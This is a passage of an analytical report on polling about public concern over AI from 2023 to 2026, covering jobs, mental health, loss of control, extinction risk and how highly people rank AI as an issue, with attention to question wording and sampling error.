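The share of workers who fear for their own jobs was already 35% in July 2023 and has barely changed since, despite nearly three years of news about AI and employment. Worry about the replacement of human jobs in general did not rise either. Ranked by the share of respondents who were very concerned, it tied for fourth among the 15 harms in March 2025 and was eleventh by April 2026. In the published 2026 questionnaire, several questions about AI and work come before the list of harms. If that order had any effect, it should have raised concern about jobs.

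The share of workers who expected job cuts in their own industry is harder to interpret. It fell from 48% to 31%, then rose to 41%. Only about half of YouGov's respondents have a job, so a change among workers has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant, and both changes did. But it would be odd for workers to become far more optimistic about their industries and then lose most of that optimism within a year, while their fear for their own jobs stayed level.

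A change in wording could explain the swings. In April 2026 YouGov asked workers whether advances in AI would raise or lower the number of jobs in their current industry, and also offered "have no effect" and "not sure" as answers. In its article on the June 2025 results, YouGov describes the question similarly and treats the August 2024 figure as comparable, but does not give the wording for either date. The middle reading of 31% may also have been an outlier. In either case, it is poor evidence that workers became more relaxed about AI. The change over the whole period, from 48% to 41%, could be chance.

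Americans did become more pessimistic about jobs nationwide, but apparently not until after May 2025. That month, 73% told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, slightly below the earlier level. The share rose to 79% in 2026, an increase about twice as large as statistical significance requires. Adults under 30 changed most, with the share expecting fewer jobs rising from 62% to 75% and the share expecting AI to create jobs falling from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 75% to 84%. That is surprising because adults aged 50 to 64 had become less concerned about AI overall in Pew's surveys, and it suggests that people can grow more pessimistic about employment without feeling more uneasy about AI.

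The seven-point rise in Pew's figures, reported by TechSpot (2026), is also far too large to be chance. However, the two readings are two years apart, so the rise could have happened at any time between them. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) is the second annual report on public opinion from Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI policy. Published in December 2025, it reports that concern had increased particularly around jobs and education, and that positive sentiment had also risen slightly. If that is right, some of the change in Gallup's figures may have happened before the end of 2025.

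Forecasts could get worse while worry stayed level because most people expect the job losses to fall on someone else. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 64% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, 41% of workers expected that in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. Quinnipiac University had found the same gap in April 2025, when Americans expected job losses but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Someone who comes to expect a smaller workforce in 20 years may still feel just as secure at work today.

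Personal experience of lost work is still uncommon but may be growing. The share of Americans who said they or someone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI rose from about 9% in March 2025 to about 13% in April 2026. The change is barely significant, and people may sometimes be guessing at an employer's reasons.

### Relationships and children

Concern about relationships grew along with most other worries. Strong concern about losing face-to-face contact rose six points, a typical increase for the more social items on YouGov's list, such as creativity and manipulation.

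YouGov's list includes nothing about children. The closest item is mental health, though adults who worry about AI and mental health may be thinking of themselves or of lonely adults rather than children. Mental health was one of the two worries that grew most, and the only one of the 15 listed harms to rise significantly on the combined cut as well. Most of that rise probably came after June 2025, because YouGov's article on the June poll reported five-point increases in other worries and did not mention mental health. YouGov presumably would have mentioned it if concern had already risen by more than five points. The same reasoning applies to human oversight.

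The 2025 surveys that did ask about children show how common worry was that year, but not whether it had grown. In April, a Quinnipiac University poll found Americans largely united in their concern about AI's impact on the youngest generation. In June, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of parents worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship with one.

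Trippenbach and colleagues think that concern may have grown since then, because the interviews took place before the news coverage of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. That is plausible, but nobody had repeated the question. They also argue that anxiety about AI's social consequences is "potentially intensifying", partly because more people in the Seismic survey were concerned about relationships (60%) than about jobs (57%). Those figures can't support that conclusion, because one worry can be more common than another and still be shrinking.

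### Energy and the environment

In September 2025, 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the share for AI was 72%. These figures come from *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

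This concern was widespread, but the survey does not show that it had grown. The university's Energy Policy Institute (EPIC) funded the poll and published a longer account of it. EPIC (2025) compares several answers with those from earlier years. For example, the share of people willing to pay a $1 monthly carbon fee fell from 52% in 2021 to 38%. But that account gives no earlier figure for concern about AI.

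AP-NORC asked about AI in a survey that was mostly about climate change, energy policy and electric cars, so respondents already had the environment in mind, which may have affected the level of concern they reported. The question was also about AI's environmental impact, not electricity bills. A household that objects to paying for a new data centre's power lines may care little about emissions, or the reverse. Neither YouGov's list nor Gallup's questions about AI and work cover energy, so the claim that worry about bills grew during 2025 needs other evidence.

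### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

Two claims about public concern over losing control of AI contradict each other, and both rely on the Seismic Foundation. According to one, which circulated online in 2026, Seismic found that this concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was holding steady at around 60%. Trippenbach and Scala both work at Seismic and would have known if its data showed concern falling by almost half.

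Neither claim comes from a tracking survey. Trippenbach and colleagues cite two surveys for the steady 60%, one from 2023 by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Seismic's own from June 2025. The supposed fall seems to rest on a similar comparison. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents one round of interviews, so a starting figure from two years earlier almost certainly came from someone else's survey, possibly the British government's, since the dates fit.

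Differences in wording could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 67% and 36%. Verasight, an American survey company, asked 1,509 adults about several AI issues in late July and early August 2025. *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (Verasight, 2025) reports that 85% of them were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI, while 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans (*People worry AI could dominate humans*, Verasight, 2025). Without those who were only "somewhat" concerned, the figures drop to 58% and 41%.

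The same sample, in a single week, could have supported a headline that 85% of Americans feared losing control of AI, or one that 41% did. On the question about domination, switching from the looser threshold to the stricter one would make concern appear to fall from 69% to 41% even if nobody had changed their mind.

YouGov's question about declining human oversight in decision-making is the closest thing to a repeated question about control. Between March 2025 and April 2026, overall concern went from 79% to 80%, and strong concern rose from 47% to 57%. The change in overall concern fits the claim that concern was steady, and neither result fits the claim that it fell by half. But YouGov surveyed Americans, and most of the Seismic respondents were European. The question also picks up everyday concerns, such as objections to software that rejects job applications.

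Trippenbach and colleagues also say there is no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That was fair when they wrote it, since the rise in YouGov's June 2025 poll was only just statistically significant, but the April 2026 poll has weakened their claim.

### One leading worry, or a general souring?

A general rise in concern explains most of the changes. Strong concern about the 15 harms rose by an average of four points. If it had truly risen by that amount for every harm, sampling error alone would scatter the measured changes around the average with a standard deviation of about 3 points, since each change has a standard error of about 3 points. The actual standard deviation is 3.6 points.

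That comparison slightly understates the real differences. Each person rated many harms, so an unusually gloomy sample would raise most of the ratings together, and chance should spread the changes by somewhat less than 3 points. Some worries therefore probably grew more than others. The most likely are worries about human oversight and mental health, which each rose 10 points, compared with jobs, which fell 3.

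People also became more critical of AI in ways that had little to do with any particular danger. The share who did not trust it to provide accurate information rose from 43% in March 2025 to 50% in June, then fell to 45% by April 2026. Someone annoyed by a chatbot's mistakes may give gloomier answers to every later question about AI, including the one about extinction.

Job worries are the least likely to have led the change in early 2025. YouGov found that expectations about AI's effect on society worsened between March and June, but workers were no more afraid for their own jobs in June than before. In Gallup's May poll, people were no more pessimistic about jobs nationally. By 2026, more people expected AI to reduce employment. That expectation may have helped keep opinion of AI negative, or negative opinion may have made people readier to expect job losses.

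## What do people name as their main worry about AI?

When Americans explained in their own words why AI is dangerous, in 2025 surveys by Pew and Civiqs, only about a tenth of the answers were about rogue AI and about a tenth were about jobs. More people wrote that AI would stop them thinking for themselves, or that they could no longer tell what was true.

### Pew's open-ended question

In its June 2025 survey, Pew asked everyone to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked a random half of the sample a follow-up question. Anyone in that half who had rated the risks as high or very high had to give the main reason, in a text box with no length limit, according to the questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2025). This produced a group of 1,515 people. The full results, from Pew Research Center (2025), count some people under more than one reason:

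| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share | Narrower reasons within it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence on AI, laziness or less thinking 22%; harm to education, art or artists 4%; people becoming less human 3%; loss of social connection 2%; harm to creativity 1% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | Difficulty telling what is real, including deepfakes 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes 3% |
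| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over 9%; no control over AI 8% |
| Use for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% | |
| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven 6%; distrust of companies 2%; distrust of the data 1% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy or security 3%; safety 2% |
| Dealing with AI without knowing it | 2% | |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | |
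| Inequality | 2% | |
| General dislike of AI | 1% | |
| Other or unclear | 10% | |
| No answer | 16% | |

A share of 9% in a group this size has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, if weighting added as much uncertainty as it did in the full sample. The ranking in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain, and accuracy and control are too close to rank. Excluding the people who left the box empty would raise every share by about a fifth. The shares also cover only people who saw high risks, so 9% of that group is about 5% of all adults, though some people who rated the risks as medium would presumably have named the same fears.

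The largest category's label overstates how often people mentioned relationships. Most of the 27% wrote about dependence and laziness, and only 2% of respondents mentioned losing social connection. Yet Kennedy and colleagues report that when Pew asked directly in the same survey, 50% of Americans said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 53% said it would make them worse at thinking creatively. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic on both questions, with 58% expecting relationships to suffer, compared with 40% of people aged 65 and over.

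Answers about job loss show the same gap between prompted and unprompted concern. Another Pew result found that 56% of the public were highly concerned about AI leading to job loss, according to the host of an interview by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit with a podcast largely about AI. Only 9% of those who saw high risks mentioned job loss unprompted.

Earlier questions in Pew's survey may have inflated the three largest categories. Before writing their answers, respondents had said whether they could recognise AI-made pictures, video and text, how much control they had over AI in their own lives, and how concerned they were that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. Those subjects closely match the top three categories, and none of the earlier questions was about jobs or extinction. However, dependence also ranks high in surveys with other questionnaires.

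### What did people mean by "control"?

In Pew's survey, AI taking over and job loss were each named by 9%. Many secondary accounts report 17% for control and 9% for jobs. Both figures are correct, but only about half of the control answers were about AI taking over, so a reader could wrongly conclude that fear of rogue AI was twice as common as fear of unemployment.

The other half, "no control over AI", probably includes much frustration with lawmakers and companies, like the answer about slow regulation that Kennedy and colleagues chose to illustrate the category. Some of it may also be about rogue AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which machines kill people. She read out one answer that a colleague had tagged as a Terminator scenario,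 from a respondent who thought AI had already surpassed human intellect and that scientists did not fully understand it.

Saying that AI is "taking over" can be a fairly mild complaint. A teacher in Pew's survey wrote that AI was "slowly taking over" human traits such as curiosity and critical thinking, and she plainly did not mean that machines would seize power. Kennedy and colleagues use her answer to illustrate weakened abilities, so they evidently did not take the phrase literally in her case. Other answers would have been harder to classify. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that 9% of this group gave catastrophic concern as a main reason, and 17% is close to the highest figure consistent with the data.

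Pew asked 421 people in the other half of the sample why they rated AI's *benefits* as low, and even fewer gave answers about control. Weakened abilities and connections were again the most common answer, at 32%, while 7% named job loss and 4% named AI taking over.

### Why people call AI unsafe

Civiqs asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and analysed 4,565 written answers collected between April and August 2025. An AI system helped sort the answers into 11 categories, and staff reviewed the results. Civiqs left out people who did not think AI was unsafe or who seemed confused, and weighted the rest to match registered voters. It put each person in one category, so its percentages add up to 100. The right-hand columns give the nearest match in Pew's results.

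| Civiqs category | Civiqs | Nearest Pew category | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% | Misinformation; AI mistakes | 6%; 3% |
| Malicious use | 14% | Use for bad purposes | 11% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | No control over AI | 8% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | Dependence, laziness or less thinking | 22% |
| Job displacement and social or economic impact | 9% | Job loss | 9% |
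| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% | Difficulty telling what is real | 11% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | AI taking over | 9% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% | Privacy or security | 3% |
| Biased programming and output | 7% | None | |
| Environmental impact | 2% | Harm to the environment | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% | Harm to education, art or artists | 4% |

The categories match only roughly, but the two surveys had similar results for takeover, jobs and the environment. The largest differences were in dependence, which was twice as common at Pew, and false output, which was more than twice as common at Civiqs. The wording probably explains much of this. "Unsafe" suggests a malfunctioning product, and many Civiqs respondents complained that chatbots make things up. A "risk for society" more readily suggests a slow change in how people think. Pew's earlier question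 about people's abilities may have widened the gap.

The Civiqs answers also include takeover fears about the future. One respondent thought AI was too undeveloped to be a problem now but might act outside its makers' limits in 10 to 15 years.

### When people rate a list of worries

The results of a rating exercise depend on which concerns the researchers list. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study of 403 Americans run by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and research on reasoning. In October 2025, participants rated 16 concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples.

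Misinformation, including deepfakes, had the highest average rating, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. The rest, in descending order, were job loss, concentration of power, autonomous weapons, giving up control to AI, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality, secret use of AI, superintelligence, low-quality content, relationships with AI, and the suffering of AI systems.

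Most of that order is uncertain because many neighbouring items had overlapping confidence intervals, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, and AI suffering was clearly last. Although superintelligence ranked thirteenth, it still averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other item except AI suffering. Its definition began by calling it a "hypothetical scenario", a label no other definition used, and this may have lowered its rating.

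People who worried about one risk, such as plagiarism, usually worried about others too, such as autonomous weapons. A single factor, which Travis M. interprets as a person's overall concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Longer descriptions of the risks raised the average rating by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant, even though the longer description of superintelligence warned that it could end all life on earth.

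Participants came from an online recruitment platform, and 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they may not resemble the public. The list's omissions are a bigger problem for determining what worries people most. It left out energy use, data centres and children's access to inappropriate content, as Travis M. acknowledges. It also had no item on dependence or weaker thinking, the most common answer in Pew's survey.

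Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, did include dependence among the 20 harms listed in its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common worry nationally, at 64%, and in every state. Dependence came second, with 56% worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. These figures count anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which is a low threshold. Anthropic also found that people were more concerned about misuse, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

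Job loss was therefore the leading worry in Anthropic's large survey but a minor one in two others, including Pew's. These results are compatible if most people agree that job loss is a serious problem when it is mentioned, but think of something else first. Sample size doesn't settle whether jobs dominate public concern, because the questions measured different things.

### Worries that are neither extinction nor money

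Most of the written answers were about neither fear of superintelligence nor anger about jobs and bills, the two concerns often contrasted in the dispute over 2025. In Civiqs' survey, 8% chiefly feared autonomous AI and 9% chiefly feared job loss and its social effects, leaving 83% with another main concern. That 83% includes the 2% who chiefly objected to the environmental impact, a category that covers strain on electrical grids. Neither survey had a category for energy bills.

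Many of the remaining answers count as everyday concerns under a broad definition, since people can encounter deepfakes, scams and lazy thinking in ordinary life. By that definition, everyday concerns are much more common than catastrophic ones, partly because the category includes almost everything except catastrophe. The worries in it have little in common. For example, people who fear dependence expect AI to be useful enough to rely on, while those who complain about invented facts think it doesn't work well, and better job protection would address neither worry.

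A few of the "use for bad purposes" answers could also belong on the catastrophic side, if they came from people who fear, for example, a terrorist with a biological weapon. But the examples Pew and Civiqs give are mostly about scams, hacking and propaganda. Even if a tenth of Pew's misuse answers were about catastrophes, they would add only about one percentage point to the 9% who feared a takeover.

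The findings on relationships and children also don't fit the everyday account well. Relationships with AI came 15th of 16 in Clearer Thinking's ratings, and few people in Pew's survey mentioned the loss of social connection unprompted. Neither set of written answers had a category for children, although some people, including the teacher, raised them when writing about learning. The Seismic Foundation found that parents worry a great deal about both subjects when asked, but they may not regard them as the main danger of AI.

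### Why a common worry may not have grown

The number of people who share a worry is weak evidence of whether it caused a change in opinion. If a quarter of the public had feared dependence on AI every year since 2022, that fear could top every survey without explaining any of the rise in concern. In YouGov's polls, for example, strong worry about mental health started far below strong worry about deepfakes but rose twice as much.

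The written answers don't show which worries grew. Pew Research Center gives no earlier results for its open-ended question, though it does for several other questions in the same survey. Civiqs found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on the world rose from 43% to 49% between April and August 2025. But it published the written answers from those months as a single set, so readers can't tell whether any reason became more common as opinion worsened.

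Repeating Pew's question would help, but the results would need careful interpretation because Pew asks it only of people who rate the risks as high. If job losses led many more people to rate the risks as high, the share naming dependence would fall even if nobody had stopped worrying about it.

The film references are another reason for caution, because they don't show when a person's fear of AI began. *2001* came out in 1968 and *Terminator* in 1984, and Yam thinks such films primed people to fear AI long before today's chatbots. In the summer of 2025, someone who cited Skynet, the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films, may have been reacting to a recent warning about superintelligence, or may have feared AI for 40 years.

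## How many people say AI could end humanity, and how firm are those answers?

Roughly a tenth to three-quarters of people say AI could end humanity, depending on how pollsters ask. The share is highest when polls describe the danger and invite people to agree, and lowest when people have to bring it up themselves.

### When the pollster states the danger

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and industry figures signed it. A few days later, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Asking about support instead of agreement gave similar results, with 58% in favour and 22% opposed.

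The AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, found that 70% to 76% of voters agreed with similar statements. In its first poll, which YouGov ran, 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). It is easy to agree with that claim, because an event can be catastrophic without killing everyone and "could" includes even unlikely events. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled such polls, notes that the AI Policy Institute advocates caution about AI and that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda.

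YouGov asks people to rate their concern about extinction on a scale, rather than to endorse a statement. In early April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that earlier questions had made people fearful, including one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov polled another 1,000 people without asking those questions first. The second poll listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and let people first say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. 10% said it was impossible, and 46% were again concerned.

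YouGov has since repeated the question several times. MarketingProfs reported the 2024 result.

| Date of YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

The rise that began in 2025 therefore only returned Americans' fear of extinction to its April 2023 level. The ten-point fall in between is far too large to be chance, and an unusual sample is unlikely to explain it because two polls in a row had low readings. Both 2023 polls came soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development, so the publicity may have temporarily raised concern.

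### Other readings from 2025 and 2026

A much-quoted figure from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) is the share of voters who said AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it among their top two issues. It comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. On separate questions, 27% of all respondents said extinction was likely and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

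The headline describes those people loosely. Presumably many more than 27% think AI *could* end humanity, and voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. But the figures do give reason to doubt how much the belief matters to people. Of the 27% who called extinction likely, only roughly 7% (about 2% of all voters) put AI in their top two issues, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did so.

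Another headline that needs more caution is Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, which describes a survey of 1,770 adults by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) from late October 2025. In that survey, 61% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass people. If most people also called the destruction of humanity likely, at least a tenth must have called both outcomes likely. This overlap suggests that some people used "somewhat likely" to mean "I wouldn't rule it out", though the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Respondents had also answered up to 19 questions about AI by then, including some about chatbot addiction and erotic relationships with chatbots.

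### When people choose or name the danger themselves

Far fewer people choose AI when asked to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In mid-August 2025, YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes, and only 16% chose robots or AI. Seven weeks earlier, 43% of people on the same panel had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. On a similar YouGov list in Britain, about 17% chose AI in 2023.

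Comparing that list with the ratings from April 2023 shows how much the format matters for each threat:

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Among up to three likeliest causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

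Every figure is lower in the right-hand column, partly because people could choose only three causes. But AI's figure drops more than the one for asteroids and ends up below it, probably because people worry about AI more than they expect it to kill everyone. In the 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth of nine threats by concern but close to the bottom by likelihood, although 44% called it at least somewhat likely to end humanity.

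The figure falls further when people aren't given a list to choose from. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had earlier asked a similar question and found that 7% of people named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

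The gap between Rethink Priorities' 9% and YouGov's 17% in Britain would be larger if people had given the same number of answers in both surveys. Almost everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average, which should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

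Together the polls give a wide range of answers to what sounds like a single question:

| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event (Benton Institute) | US voters, 2023 | 83% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Rethink Priorities) | US adults, 2023 | 59% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | US adults, 2026 | 45% |
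| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (Jain) | US voters, 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction, chosen from a list (YouGov) | US adults, 2025 | 16% |
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction, with no list (Rethink Priorities) | British adults, 2024 | 9% |

### What chance do people give it?

In its June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities also asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance, but the median was about 15% and the mean was 26%.

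The same set of answers can produce such different averages when most are low and a few are very high. In an invented example, ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% and the mean is about 26%, much as in the real survey. Someone can therefore make the public look calm or alarmed by choosing which average to quote.

The median is close to some well-known expert estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Rethink Priorities mentions a survey of AI researchers with a median of around 5% to 10%.

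Many people probably use a number like 15% to mean "I doubt it", so their answers don't show that the public shares Hinton's view. When Rethink Priorities offered worded answers in an earlier survey instead of asking for a number, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". If views stayed the same between the two surveys, at least 16% of the public would call extinction "not at all likely" and also put its chance at 15% or more. A different time limit could account for some of this overlap. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who give percentages may not understand exactly what those numbers imply.

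### Why agreement and low estimates can go together

People can agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority while thinking it very unlikely. A 1% chance of losing the world's roughly 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which is reason enough to take the risk seriously.

Whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement is a poor guide to how likely they thought extinction was. Half of the public put the chance at about 15% or less, but 59% agreed with the statement, so at least 9% did both. And 26% disagreed with it, but only 13% saw no chance of extinction, so at least half of those who disagreed thought there was some chance.

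Rethink Priorities then ran another survey to find out why people disagreed. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers sorted the written explanations of 342 people, who made up about 31% of a new sample. Some gave more than one reason:

| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
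| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people with other priorities objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and many others mentioned climate change. The statement combines the claim that AI could cause extinction with the claim that the risk belongs in the same class as nuclear war, so someone who accepts the danger but not the comparison has to disagree with the whole sentence. Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people).

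People who gave "not yet" answers often assumed that a danger that hasn't arrived needs no attention now. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that people were still here 39 years later. Another complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably transcribe text messages.

Only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed with the statement and gave as their reason that AI would not cause extinction. This figure does not show that the other 93% expect extinction, because the researchers did not formally analyse the explanations of people who agreed or were neutral. The sample was also unweighted, and people may have made up their reasons after choosing an answer.

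### The case that these are weak opinions

Most people have probably spent little time thinking about whether AI will end humanity, but nearly all will answer when a pollster asks. Political scientists call opinions formed on the spot non-attitudes. They tend to depend on whatever the question brought to mind, and people rarely act on them.

In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race when asked before the survey mentioned any particular cause. Later in the survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about humanity ending in general. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than a broader possibility that includes it. Naming AI may have the same effect. When YouGov asked in 2026, 41% were concerned about "a technology"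 ending the human race, compared with 45% for AI alone. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the broader category includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so it should have worried clearly more people.

A quarter of Americans also said they were concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, so some of the 46% who said so about AI would probably say it about almost any disaster. A tenth of respondents were concerned about all nine threats. Some of them may be anxious, and others may have clicked down the page without reading.

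Asking how "concerned" people are about a possibility is also ambiguous, because some will think of how likely it is and others of how bad it would be. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but will almost certainly never happen could honestly answer "very concerned".

There is less direct evidence of acquiescence. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Both can be true, so agreeing with both isn't a sign of carelessness. On two conflicting statements, 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9% that it would make life worse. Those shares total about 80%, so acquiescence didn't push them above 100%. Some people may still have agreed with both, and no comparable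 pair exists for extinction.

### The case for taking them seriously

YouGov got 46% twice in April 2023 despite changing much of the survey, and Conjointly, another research company, got a similar result with the same question. In three countries, surveys that gave no list of options found that between 7% and 11% of people named AI. These results are too consistent to be random, but consistency can't show that a question measures firm belief, since a question that exaggerates concern will do so every time.

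YouGov also tested wording in 2023 by giving random groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it added the critics' reply that AI could bring enormous benefits, so people were not simply swayed by the last argument they read. But supporting a short pause commits people to much less than believing that AI may kill everyone, and answers about extinction could change more with the wording.

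Asking the same people again is a better test of how firm their answers are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people twice in 2026, about four months apart, whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation for how often they used AI, which they should know fairly well, was 0.66. Most people therefore seem to have a general attitude to AI that lasts from one survey to the next. However, the 0.64 figure leaves out people who were unsure, and Annenberg did not ask about extinction.

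Concern about extinction does not seem to come mainly from ignorance of AI. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age could explain much of this, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as people aged 65 and over. Some people who said they knew a great deal about AI may also have overestimated their knowledge.

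It is harder to judge whether early polls on a little-discussed issue predict later opinion. YouGov's April 2023 figure of 46% closely matched opinion in April 2026, after three years of news about AI, but was far from opinion at the end of 2024. For the British list, the early result was a worse guide. Only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2016, less than a third of the share in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

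Jain thinks opinion could change quickly once the dangers become real to people. He compares AI with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. In his example, polls showed that ending *Roe* was unpopular but greatly underestimated the strength of that opinion, which badly hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. But abortion had been a leading political issue for decades, so voters' views on it were probably much more settled than their views on AI and extinction are now.

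## How high does AI rank among the issues people care about?

AI ranks low. In 2026, no more than about 1% of Americans named it, or technology in general, as the country's most important problem, and around 5% of voters chose it from a list as one of their top two issues. Its importance has grown since 2025, but from a very low level. The clearest signs that it affects elections involve data centres.

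Rankings matter because politicians can usually ignore an opinion that many people hold but few vote on. Suppose 70% of voters want strict rules for AI, but the issue decides the votes of only 1%. If that 1% divides like everyone else, a politician who opposes the rules risks losing 0.7% of the vote and may gain 0.3%. Donations from AI companies could easily outweigh the potential net loss of 0.4%. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that political elites and institutions largely determine policy when an issue has low salience. They also point to new campaign funds that aim to elect opponents of AI regulation, much as the cryptocurrency industry had backed its own allies.

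In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections. Only 6% chose AI and data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave similar answers about AI (7% and 5%).

### Problems people name without a list

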